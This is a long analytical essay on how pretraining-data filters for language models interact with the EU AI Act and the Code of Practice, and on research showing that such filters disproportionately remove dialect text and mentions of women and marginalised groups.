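The EU's encouragement to filter comes from a single line in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues). Measure 5.1 gives eight examples of safety mitigations, the first of which is "filtering and cleaning training data". Others include monitoring a model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, and limiting who can use it. A company that signs the Code commits to appropriate mitigations, which need not include filtering.

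The Code is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Its safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk, which are the most advanced models and come from a small number of companies. The Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, as well as xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not on the list. The AI Act requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to assess and reduce those risks, but providers that do not sign the Code can show compliance in another way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

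Measure 5.1 gives the example of filtering data that could give a model undesirable tendencies, such as "unfaithful chain-of-thought traces", which are written reasoning steps that do not reflect how a model reached its answer. Developers mostly use such traces in the later stages of training, so a signatory could follow the example without removing anything from its pretraining corpus.

The requirement that mitigations be robust may do more to encourage pretraining filters. Measure 5.1 requires mitigations to withstand attempts to defeat them, such as finetuning, and to suit how the company releases the model. If a company lets anyone download its model's weights, it can no longer monitor how people use the model or restrict access to it, and users can train away its refusals. Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data is then one of the few options left. The case for filtering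 is weaker if people can use the model only through the company's servers, because the other mitigations remain available.

The Code also favours precise filters. One of its recitals, the introductory statements that explain its purpose, encourages methods that reduce biosecurity risks without unduly reducing useful biomedical abilities, and acknowledges that this takes more technical effort. A filter for hazardous dual-use biology fits this description if it leaves ordinary medicine in the corpus, but a blocklist of swear words does not, and a provider would struggle to explain how it reduces a systemic risk. The Chinese categories concentrate on political, abusive and unlawful content, so the European and Chinese rules encourage largely different filters.

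### Filtering by choice

Outside these rules, developers generally filter by choice. The Code does not call for providers of smaller general-purpose models to remove toxic text. The Interim Measures exempt companies and research institutions that develop generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. Even Anthropic, which has signed the Code and built a hazard filter, could in principle have relied on other mitigations.

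A recent EU ban also leaves developers a choice of method. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate content, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Providers need adequate technical safeguards to sell their systems in the EU. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples, both of which can work without changing the training data. Developers might also remove sexual images before training, but this alone may not be enough because a model can sometimes combine innocent material into something harmful.

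Quality filters have the least legal support. China's Article 7 comes closest to requiring them, since it obliges providers to increase the quality of training data. But the article concerns the data's truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity, and a classifier that scores resemblance to a reference set does not directly test for any of these. A provider that relied on such a classifier to comply with Article 7 might even make its data less diverse.

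## Whether the duties collide, and for whom

Under the AI Act, the company responsible for the quality of a system's data is often not the company that filtered it. Article 10 binds the provider of a high-risk system, while the maker of a general-purpose model usually chooses the pretraining filter. The model maker's own duties, set out in a separate chapter, mainly concern documentation and, for the most advanced models, systemic risk. They do not require the data to be representative or complete.

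A firm that sells software for scoring CVs might pay for access to another company's language model rather than train one. It sends the model each CV with the job description and receives a score that determines the applicant's place in a ranking. A recruiter then decides whom to interview.

This use is high-risk because Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". The recruiter's involvement does not change this. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems* reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, high-risk systems must have human oversight, and having it does not take a system out of the category.

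### What the firm has to prove

Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), including staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, studied nearly the same case in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. They turned Articles 9 to 15 and the Act's list of technical documentation into 94 requirements and wrote 488 questions to help a recruitment software provider collect its evidence. The provider is responsible for the conformity assessment, in which it shows that its system meets the requirements, even though someone else built the system's most important component.

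For Article 10, Punzi and colleagues apply the requirements only to testing data. The firm must show that its test applications resemble the expected applicant pool and reflect the region, the type of employer and the different ways candidates present themselves. The questions also cover whether the tests can detect biases from upstream data, which would include the effects of a pretraining filter. Elsewhere in the documentation, the firm must describe any linguistic or other groups that the system cannot handle properly.

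A test set may be too small to give statistically significant results for each group. Suppose 2% of applicants write in a regional dialect. A random test set of 1,000 applications would contain about 20 of theirs. If the system shortlists half of those, the standard error of that rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 20), or about 11 percentage points, so the firm could easily miss a sizeable disadvantage. With 500 dialect applications, which the firm would have to collect specially, the error falls to about 2 points.

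A better test is to write the same application twice, once in the dialect and once in the standard language, and compare the scores. If the dialect version consistently scores lower, the firm has found a problem but not its cause. Only the model maker can easily tell whether its filter removed most writing in the dialect, the web contained very little of it, or later finetuning biased the model toward formal prose.

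### Whether the pretraining corpus is the firm's training data

If Article 10 covers the model's pretraining corpus, the firm needs evidence about text it has never seen, in addition to testing. Article 10 has two main readings on this question.

The broad reading starts from paragraph 1, which covers high-risk systems that "make use of techniques involving the training of AI models with data". A CV scorer built on a language model seems to fit, since its scores depend on parameters the model maker fitted in pretraining. The paragraph requires the system to be "developed on the basis of" data sets that meet the quality criteria, and does not limit this to data sets the provider assembled. Kuenzler and Schmid (2025), in *Communication Bias in Large Language Models*, appear to read the article this way, since they think it requires regular audits of the data used to train large language models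 for high-risk systems, but they do not discuss a firm that buys access to somebody else's model.

The narrow reading relies on paragraph 6, which limits the duty to testing data for systems "not using techniques involving the training of AI models". Paragraph 6 begins with "for the development of high-risk AI systems", which suggests that the duty depends on how the provider developed its system, and our firm developed its system without training anything. Punzi and colleagues take this position and also treat the Act's requirement to document training data sets as inapplicable, "given the absence of training". But they take the absence of training in their case as given and do not argue against the broad reading.

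The Act's structure somewhat supports the narrow reading. Legislators wrote separate rules for general-purpose models and entitled downstream providers to only limited information about the training data. It would be strange to make those providers responsible for a corpus they have no means to inspect.

However, paragraph 6 more naturally describes software with no trained model, such as a program that awards points according to hand-written rules. The narrow reading would also let a company that trained its own CV scorer drop its duty to examine the training data for bias by switching to a bought-in model, even though applicants would face the same risk or a greater one.

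As a compromise, Paul and Nandy (2026) argue in *Governance-as-Code* that a downstream company should check that the model maker has published its summary of the training content, and then document only the layers it controls. These are any finetuning data and any documents the system looks up while running. This division of labour is sensible, but it mostly concerns documentation. It does not determine whether a system complies with Article 10 if its builder has documented every layer it controls but the pretraining corpus is badly unrepresentative.

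There is little official guidance. The European Commission's summary of Article 10 describes the requirements as applying to all data sets used in high-risk systems, including systems that involve no training. That favours the broad reading, but the summary is not binding, and it is inaccurate because paragraph 6 applies the criteria only to testing data when there is no training. The draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only whether a system is high-risk. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) reported in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that guidance on the duties would follow.

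The broad reading seems slightly better on the wording alone, but it would be hard on the firm. The phrase "to the best extent possible" softens the duties on errors and completeness, and a firm without access to the corpus can do very little about either. The phrase does not apply to representativeness, so the corpus has to be sufficiently representative however hard the firm tried, and the firm would have to prove this from whatever the model maker disclosed.

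### What the model maker has to disclose

The firm's main right to information comes from Article 53(1)(b). Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains that the model maker's documentation must let companies that build on the model understand its capabilities and limitations and comply with their own duties under the Act. The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets the minimum content, which for data is information on what the model maker used for training, testing and validation, "including the type and provenance of data and curation methodologies".

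Filtering is a curation method, so the firm should learn something about it, though how much depends on the level of detail. The transparency chapter of the Code of Practice, from a working group led by Oliver and Bommasani (2025), includes a form for this documentation that specifies who may see each item. The authorities in the table are the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the Commission, and the national regulators. Both receive the information only if the AI Office requests it.

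| Information about the training data | The firm | The authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Type of data, such as text or images | Yes | Yes |
| Provenance, such as web crawling or user data | Yes | Yes |
| General description of cleaning and other processing | Yes | Yes |
| How the model maker obtained and selected the data | No | Yes |
| Size of the data sets | No | Yes |
| Subjects, regions and languages covered | No | Yes |
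| Methods for detecting unsuitable sources | No | Yes |
| Methods for addressing identifiable biases | No | Yes |

The recommended length for the description of cleaning is 300 words, and the form's example is removing irrelevant content such as advertisements. A model maker could complete this part properly without mentioning its toxicity classifier's threshold. The model maker also does not have to tell the firm which languages the corpus covers, though a company scoring applications in Slovenian would want to know that first. Even the authorities' version has no entry for removal rates.

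The firm can request more information. A model maker that has signed the Code must provide any additional information the firm needs to understand the model's relevant limitations or to comply with the Act, normally within 14 days. So the firm could ask how much Slovenian text the filter removed. But this right is subject to trade secret protection, and the model maker may never have measured the amount.

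Punzi and colleagues conclude that the Code does little to close the information gap. They see more promise in Article 25(4), which requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the necessary information, technical access and other assistance. A large bank might be able to negotiate for removal rates in its contract, but a small software firm that accepts a model maker's standard terms probably could not. The AI Office may recommend voluntary model terms for these agreements, but Punzi and colleagues found that it had not yet published any.

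The form's requirements do not apply to models under a free and open-source licence that meets the Act's conditions, unless the models carry systemic risk. A firm might still learn more about such a model. Olmo 3's developers, for instance, disclosed far more about their filters than the form requires.

One stated reason for giving regulators the fuller version of the disclosures is to let them assess high-risk systems whose builder did not make the model. A regulator could therefore find a weakness in the corpus that the firm had no right to know about, and use it in judging the firm's system. This also supports the broad reading, because regulators would have less need for details of the selection methods and bias measures if only the firm's testing data mattered.

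### When one company does both jobs

The model maker might instead sell the CV scorer itself. Kuenzler and Schmid explain that a company that builds its own model into a system and offers it directly must comply with both sets of duties. Such a company cannot rely on the narrow reading, because it trained the model. It also cannot argue that it lacked information or had no control over the filter, so "the best extent possible" requires much more of it than of the firm.

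The company may have filtered the corpus two years before anyone there thought of selling recruitment software, but Article 10 requires data to be assessed in view of the intended purpose. It contains no exception for data collected before the company had that purpose in mind. The safest interpretation for the company is that it has to reassess the old corpus against the new purpose and address any gaps, adding data if necessary.

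### When the firm fine-tunes the model

Fine-tuning also changes the firm's position somewhat. If the firm trains the model further on 20,000 old applications, Article 10 clearly covers those applications as training data. The firm can no longer say that its system involves no training, so it loses the protection of paragraph 6. On the broad reading, Article 10 already covered the pretraining corpus before the fine-tuning. Paul and Nandy would still limit the firm's documentation to the applications it added.

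This fine-tuning does not make the firm a model provider. According to the European Commission, a firm becomes one only if its modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute, and even then its duties as a model provider cover only the modification. For a given model, compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so a model pretrained on 15 trillion tokens would need more than 5 trillion tokens of fine-tuning to cross the threshold. The firm's 20,000 applications, at 1,000 tokens each, come to 20 million tokens, or one 750,000th of the number used in pretraining. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* likewise treats a company that sells a modestly fine-tuned system under its own brand as the provider of the system only.

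If regulators adopt the narrow reading, the firm has an incentive to leave flaws in its model uncorrected. Suppose its tests show that the system undervalues applications written in a dialect. Fine-tuning on more writing in that dialect might correct this, but it would also bring the firm under the rules for training data and give it more to document. The other duties weaken this incentive, since the firm must still manage risks to fundamental rights and test the system's accuracy.

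### Three kinds of conflict

Whether there is anything to be responsible for depends on what the filter removed and on the system's purpose.

**The removed text is irrelevant to the purpose.** A hazard filter removes protocols for making a pathogen more transmissible, and the firm builds its CV scorer on the resulting model. The system is high-risk, so Article 10 applies, but assessing an accountant or a bus driver doesn't require such protocols. The data is therefore no less complete for this purpose, and the duties don't conflict. That could change with a different purpose or a less precise filter. If the firm sells its tool to virology institutes, and the filter removed most writing about virology along with the dangerous protocols, the model may be unable to interpret the applicants' experience.

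**The filter removes relevant, harmless text by mistake.** A blocklist containing "cum", which is sexual slang as well as Latin, would discard every page that mentions a degree awarded *cum laude*. More seriously, a toxicity classifier may remove harmless writing in a dialect that some applicants use. This time the lost text is relevant to the same high-risk system, because the applicants write that way, so filtering does conflict with Article 10.

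When a safety filter removes harmless text, this does not show a conflict between two legal duties in the EU, because no EU rule requires a developer to delete harmless writing. The developer chose a filter that makes errors and set the threshold that determines how many. A better filter would keep more harmless text without keeping more toxic text, so keeping the former and removing the latter are compatible in principle.

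The clearest exception comes from the 5% rule in China's standard, which can make a provider reject harmless posts along with the rest of a source. If a company trains one model to that standard and sells it in both China and the EU, a European firm that builds on the model inherits the gaps in its training data. The company could avoid this by training two models, but that would be expensive.

**The system's purpose requires harmful text.** A system that detects threats or abuse has to recognise the kind of text that a toxicity classifier removes. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research institutions, notes in its guidance on data sets that hate speech data may suit researchers who build detectors, while model developers may decide to avoid it.

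The most familiar example, a social network's hate speech detector, is probably not high-risk. Annex III covers eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. Content moderation is not one of them. Kuenzler and Schmid discuss it under the Digital Services Act, a separate EU law on how platforms handle illegal and harmful content. That law does not set quality criteria for training data. A detector that works badly because of filtering may therefore be a serious problem without breaching Article 10.

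Annex III includes other systems that have to recognise threats, such as those that classify emergency calls. A caller may repeat a violent partner's threats word for word, and if the system ranks the call too low, someone could die. Annex III also includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour, and this category would probably cover software that searches staff messages for harassment. For these purposes, data without threats or abuse is incomplete in an important respect.

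Article 10 allows the provider to meet the criteria with a combination of data sets, so the provider can try to restore what is missing. For example, it could fine-tune a filtered model on transcripts of real emergency calls. The seriousness of the conflict then depends on how much damage this later training cannot repair, which is an empirical question.

### The argument from intended purpose

A defender of filtering might object that these conflicts are not real, since Article 10 judges data only against the intended purpose, which the provider defines. Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published* notes that the draft guidelines also emphasise the provider's description of the use. On the defender's view, a provider has complied if its system does not need the removed text, and should have chosen a different model if it does.

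The objection succeeds for the first kind of conflict. It is much weaker for the second, because applicants' ordinary writing is clearly within the purpose of a system that scores their applications. The firm could exclude applicants who write in a dialect from the system's stated purpose, but then many employers could not safely use the product. The objection is weakest for the third, where the harmful text matters because of the system's purpose.

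A common reply is that a general-purpose corpus has no single purpose. The Act, as quoted by Open Future (2025), defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and that others can integrate into many systems. When the model maker sets the threshold of its toxicity classifier, it cannot know whether a customer will use the model to score CVs or to classify emergency calls, and no threshold is right for both.

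The reply is correct about engineering but does not establish a legal conflict. Article 10 applies to one high-risk system at a time and does not require a corpus to be complete for every possible purpose. The same filtered corpus can therefore be adequate for the CV scorer and inadequate for the emergency service. In the second case, the model maker is not in breach unless it also provides the emergency system.

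Advising the firm to choose a different model also has limited value. The minimum disclosures do not include which models kept the text the firm needs. Many developers may also use similar filters, in which case switching would achieve little. It is worthwhile for the firm to test several models on its own applications and pick the best, but even that model may perform badly for some applicants.

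The model maker can protect itself fairly easily by using the Code's form to list the types of system into which customers should not integrate its model, which could include systems for emergency services or recruitment. This at least gives customers a useful warning. But if most model makers did this, builders of high-risk systems would have fewer models to choose from, and the filtered text would still be missing from the corpus.

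A strict collision, in which one company cannot obey one rule without breaking another, is therefore rare under EU law. It would arise only if the same company made both the model and the high-risk system, a rule obliged it to remove certain text, and the system's purpose required that text. The Code of Practice does not create such an obligation, because filtering is only one of the mitigations it suggests. The more common difficulty is that the firm has to meet Article 10 but the model maker, which does not have to meet it, controls the filter.

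## What filters remove, and whose language is lost

Model makers seldom publish how much text their filters removed from any one group. Most of the evidence comes from outside researchers who compared a corpus before and after filtering, or who rebuilt published filters and ran them on ordinary web pages. They have shown that some filters remove far more text from certain groups than from others. It is much less certain that the finished model works worse for those groups as a result.

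### Measuring the loss

For a group g, the removal rate is

r_g = documents removed from group g ÷ documents collected from group g

If the group made up a share p_g of the corpus before filtering, its share afterwards is

p′_g = p_g(1 − r_g) ÷ Σₕ pₕ(1 − rₕ)

The sum in the denominator runs over every group h, including g, and gives the fraction of the whole corpus that survives.

Suppose a corpus has one million documents, 2% of them in one dialect. The filter removes 42% of the dialect documents and 6% of the rest, leaving 11,600 of the 20,000 dialect documents and 921,200 of the other 980,000. The dialect's share falls from 2% to about 1.24% (11,600 ÷ 932,800). Filtering therefore removes less than 7% of the corpus but reduces the dialect's share of it by 38%.

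For representativeness, it is better to compare the fractions of text that survive filtering (1 − r, where r is the removal rate) than the removal rates themselves, which can mislead when they are very low or very high. Suppose a classifier removes 0.9% of one group's text and 0.3% of everyone else's. The group's removal rate is three times as high, yet its share of the data falls only from 2% to 1.99%. A quality filter might remove 90% of the text in a dialect and 80% of the rest. The dialect's text is then half as likely to survive, and its share falls from 2% to about 1%.

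A group's share is also an incomplete measure. A filter that removed 42% of every group's text would not change any shares, but the model would have 8,400 fewer documents from which to learn the dialect. For a dialect that is scarce online, that could be a more serious loss than a smaller share.

Filters can remove text written by members of a group, such as a post about basketball in African American English, or text about a group, such as a newspaper report on a same-sex wedding. A model trained without the posts will probably be worse at interpreting what job applicants write in African American English. Removing the wedding reports leaves the model with less varied information about gay couples, even if it can interpret their writing well.

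### Why filters discard harmless text

The simplest filtering errors come from word lists. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) explain in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* that the list behind C4 began as a way to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. Blocking too much does little harm there, because few people will miss a suggestion, but in C4 a single match deleted the whole document.

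The list includes slurs that members of the insulted group have reclaimed. Dodge and colleagues cite research in which people found one such word less offensive from a Black speaker than from a white one, but a word list contains no information about the speaker. Words for identities cause similar problems. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran a list derived from Hatebase, a lexicon of hate speech, on ordinary web sentences. The five most frequent matches were "slave", "married to", "blacks", "dykes" and "of white", so filtering with this list would remove many sentences from history books and biographies.

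Toxicity classifiers can take some account of context, but they learn from labels that people assign. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises a 2019 experiment by Sap and colleagues, who found that features of African American English correlated with toxicity labels in widely used datasets. Models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in the dialect offensive. At least part of the problem lay in the labelling rather than in the tweets themselves, because annotators were significantly less likely to call the same tweets offensive when told which dialect they were probably in.

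In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five collections of labelled tweets. The classifiers from all five tended to label tweets in African American English as abusive at substantially higher rates than tweets in standard American English.

Toxicity labels also depend on who the annotators are. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A classifier trained on their labels would remove harmless posts and keep abusive ones. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) gives some reason to worry about this in practice, because the Perspective API's scores for anti-Black language matched these annotators' ratings better than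 other people's.

Classifiers also learn from which words appear together. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) explain in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* that a model can learn to treat a minority group's name as a sign of abuse, because a lot of abuse is aimed at minorities and names them.

Quality classifiers have a different weakness in their choice of reference texts. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, point out that fairly privileged people write most of Wikipedia, published books and popular news. To study the effect of this, they rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter, used it to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers, and matched the schools to census data.

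Articles from bigger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, but each effect was modest. A doubling of local home values was associated with an average score about one percentage point higher, as was a 14-point increase in the share of the county's population living in urban areas. Together, the school and neighbourhood variables explained about 14% of the variation between schools. Topic mattered far more. Among opinion articles, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Articles that used "I" or "you" scored about 5 points lower.

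Gururangan and colleagues reported these scores but did not convert them into removal rates. But the scores make it hard to defend the filter as a neutral test of good writing, because it rated reliable and unreliable news sources about the same and favoured prose over Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and drama.

A related filter measures how predictable a text is to a small language model and discards text that is too unpredictable. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this effectively removes minority dialects. This would be expected if the small model learned from a narrow corpus such as Wikipedia, since it would predict an unfamiliar dialect poorly, much as it does garbled text.

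Filtering rules can affect some writers more than others even when they aren't meant to favor any kind of language. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, used that page to infer where the owner was based and what they did, and tested ten filters on another page from the same site. One filter was the set of rules on length, repetition and symbols used for Gopher, a 2021 language model. It removed 31% of pages from Eastern Asia and 30% from Southern Asia, against 26% from Northern Europe and North America. A page from Eastern Asia was therefore about 7% less likely to survive than one from Northern Europe.

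Differences by subject were much larger. The same rules removed 19% of pages from legal sites and 47% from sites about women's fashion. They removed 16% of pages by counsellors and 42% by jewellery designers. Lucy and colleagues examined some of the heavily filtered pages and found that they often listed products and had probably relied on pictures, so many may have been poor training text anyway. A company that builds a CV scorer on such a corpus might still want to check how the scorer handles designers' applications.

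### African American English in web corpora

The best-known removal rates are from 2021 and cover one old corpus, C4. Dodge and colleagues ran a dialect classifier on the versions of C4 filtered with and without the word list, and gave each document the label with the highest predicted probability. The classifier was trained on 60 million tweets with known locations, combined with census data on race and ethnicity.

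The word list removed 42% of documents labelled as African American English and 32% of those labelled as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% for White-aligned English and 7.2% for other English. After filtering, 97.8% of the corpus was White-aligned English and 0.07% was African American English.

To see what kind of text the list had removed, Dodge and colleagues also sorted 100,000 of the discarded documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Sixteen clusters, holding 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others concerned medicine, science, law and politics. Among mentions of different groups, those of sexual orientation were the most likely to be filtered out. The researchers read a sample of 50 discarded documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. The list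 removed much of what its users wanted to remove, but it also removed discussions of same-sex marriage.

But in *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) revealed a serious problem with the dialect figures. They used the same dialect classifier on 12 corpora, and also asked three native speakers of African American English to judge 1,054 of the C4 texts it had picked out. Where the classifier gave the dialect a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, the speakers found identifiable features of it in only 45% of the texts. Where the probability was at least 0.9, they found them in 23%. Many of the wrongly labelled texts were lists of search terms or names of artists such as Lil Wayne.

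The 42% is therefore the removal rate for documents that a classifier trained on tweets labels as African American English, and probably more than half of those documents are something else. The rate for genuine writing in the dialect could be higher or lower. If spam pages full of rappers' names also tend to contain swear words, they will have pushed the figure up. Deas and colleagues counted 447,032 such documents in the version of C4 filtered without the word list and 280,604 in the version filtered with it, which implies a removal rate of 37%. That is close to 42%, but it relies on the same classifier, so it is uncertain for the same reason.

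Some of the genuine dialect text was not very representative either. About 12% of the documents labelled as African American English in filtered C4 overlapped substantially with hip hop lyrics. The annotators thought a native speaker was unlikely to have written 51% of the texts that contained features of the dialect. Some came from companies' social media accounts imitating the dialect to sell things. A developer who restored everything with this label would get a lot of lyrics and advertising, and not much ordinary conversation.

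Deas and colleagues also show that C4 had little African American English to remove. Documents labelled as African American English made up about 0.11% of C4 without the word list and about 0.07% with it. Earlier filtering may partly explain this, because C4's developers had already dropped pages with fewer than five sentences and pages that a language detector was not at least 99% sure were English. Speakers of a dialect also do much of their writing, and nearly all their talking, where a web crawl does not reach. Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may influence representation more than filtering does.

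The differences across corpora are consistent with an effect of filtering. The share was lowest, at 0.0009%, in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only pages that a classifier labels educational. It was highest, at 0.18%, in RedPajama-v2, which had undergone relatively little filtering. The corpora also differ in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of filtering.

Deas and colleagues ran a more direct test on 16 recent filters, including language detectors, toxicity classifiers and quality classifiers. They used documents from RedPajama-v2 that the dialect classifier labelled with at least 80% confidence, half as African American English and half as White-aligned English. Thirteen filters gave the African American English documents lower average scores, which makes removal more likely. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a reference text, which is a little surprising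 given how formal Wikipedia is.

This result is useful because it covers filters that developers still use. However, average scores don't show how many documents a filter removes, because that depends on how many fall below its threshold. The selection rule also favoured the documents whose labels the native speakers had trusted least. Most current filters probably disadvantage the dialect, but the evidence doesn't support quoting a figure of 42% for them.

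### Mentions of women and men

Stranisci and Hardmeier studied text written about people rather than by them. They drew five samples of about 103,000 English web documents each from an August 2024 crawl and found the sentences that named a person with an entry in Wikidata, a public database. Each sample contained about 128,000 such mentions. They sorted the people by gender and by origin, either Western or "post-colonial". The post-colonial category includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. Then they applied seven filters: two word lists, three toxicity classifiers and two quality classifiers.

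The table gives the percentage of mentions each filter removed. The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, gives women's share of the mentions that remained. Before filtering, women accounted for 21.5% of mentions.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women | Women's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3% | 21.2% |
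| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 21.4% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 21.5% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 21.4% |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% | 21.4% |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia reference | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% | 22.1% |
| Quality classifier, Reddit-linked reference | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% | 24.7% |

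Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filters meant to reduce harm systematically worsen the underrepresentation of women. They are mostly right about the direction of the effect. The C4 list removed mentions of Western women nearly twice as often as mentions of Western men, and two of the toxicity classifiers removed them at least three times as often. But removal rates are so low that women's share barely changes. For Perspective, the gap between Western women and Western men is four or five mentions per sample.

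The quality classifiers, by contrast, removed mentions of men more often than mentions of women. The classifier that used pages linked from Reddit as its reference removed 44.6% of mentions of Western men and about a third of mentions of women, which raised women's share by more than three percentage points. The reason is unclear, but Lucy and colleagues' results suggest that subject matter could be responsible, if men appear more often in the kinds of page that the classifier scores low. Not every filter, then, harms the group that is already underrepresented.

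The results on regional origin are mixed. The C4 list removed more mentions of Western people than of post-colonial people of the same gender, while the Hatebase list did the reverse.

The small overall losses were also concentrated among women in certain occupations. Among the mentions of Western women that word lists and toxicity classifiers removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among the most common in the unfiltered text. Among the removed mentions of post-colonial women, "model" was overrepresented. The developers presumably intended some of these removals, but a small overall loss can still include most of the text about a few occupations.

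Real filters may also remove more than the table suggests. Stranisci and Hardmeier used the word lists to flag individual sentences, while C4's developers deleted every document that contained a listed word. Longer documents are more likely to contain one. According to the sizes that Dodge and colleagues give for the two versions of C4, the word list removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens.

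The method works only for people notable enough to have a Wikidata entry, so it cannot measure the loss of text about ordinary women or about groups that writers describe without naming anyone.

### The 2026 audit of filters and guardrails

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tried to fill that gap by searching for named people and for words such as "woman", "transgender" and the names of nationalities. They tested four filters on sentences from about 103,000 web documents. They also tested three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs during use. For each group, the table shows the percentage of sentences mentioning it that each system flagged.

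| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list (filter) | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Hatebase word list (filter) | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Dolma toxicity classifier (filter) | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| HateBERT classifier (filter) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 (guardrail) | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
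| Qwen3Guard (guardrail) | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

Stranisci and colleagues calculated these percentages only among the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so they are not removal rates. The C4 list flagged 76.8% of the sentences in this set that mention transgender people, not 76.8% of all sentences that mention them.

The ranking of two groups can even reverse. In a hypothetical dataset with 10,000 sentences about each group, the filters together flag 100 sentences about group A, and the C4 list accounts for 77 of them. They flag 300 about group B, and the list accounts for 146. The audit's rates would be 77% for A and 49% for B, but the list actually removes 0.77% of all sentences about A and 1.46% of those about B, which is nearly twice the rate for A.

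The guardrails did not decide which sentences entered the sample, so their figures are somewhat easier to interpret. But the flagged sentences about transgender people mostly entered the sample through the C4 list, which focuses on sexual vocabulary. The guardrails may have flagged more of these sentences because more of them were sexual. The audit does not distinguish this explanation from bias against transgender people.

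Only one filter, the C4 list, flagged transgender people much more often than cisgender people. The Hatebase list and the Dolma classifier flagged them less often, and HateBERT flagged almost nothing. The paper's figures therefore don't fully support its conclusion that all the filters and guardrails over-flag marginalised groups.

The results for regions are even more uneven. The C4 list flagged 99.3% of sentences mentioning Central America and Llama Guard flagged 95.9%, but the Dolma classifier flagged only 8.1%. Rates that close to 100% could come from a batch of similar pages, such as sex adverts that name a country, as easily as from a general bias against the region. All three flagged mentions of Western and Northern Europe less often than average.

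As part of the audit, two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and said whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. One filter, for instance, flagged a sentence on how doctors examine warts. The students' reasons for keeping text included practical information, political viewpoints and first-person testimony.

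If these figures are typical, most of what filters remove is worth keeping, but there are several reasons to think they are too high. Stranisci and colleagues deliberately oversampled sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, which are probably borderline. The students judged isolated sentences, and a sentence that looks harmless alone may come from an abusive page. Two students from one discipline also cannot represent the public, especially since they agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

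### From lost text to worse service

Filtering out a group's text harms a user only if it makes the model worse at handling that group's language and this affects what the user gets. Researchers have tested the first effect directly, though not recently.

For *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on versions of C4 filtered with Perspective. Removing documents that scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 left 85%, 57% or 22% of the corpus, respectively. They measured each model's loss, the average of −log p per token, on tweets in different dialects. A higher loss means the model predicts the text less well.

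The unfiltered model did worse on African American English, with a loss of 5.53, than on White-aligned English, with a loss of 4.77. Filtering raised the loss on both, but more on African American English. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about male and female actors almost equally well, but the filtered models did worse on those about women. Among the ethnic groups tested, filtering raised the loss most on sentences about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best.

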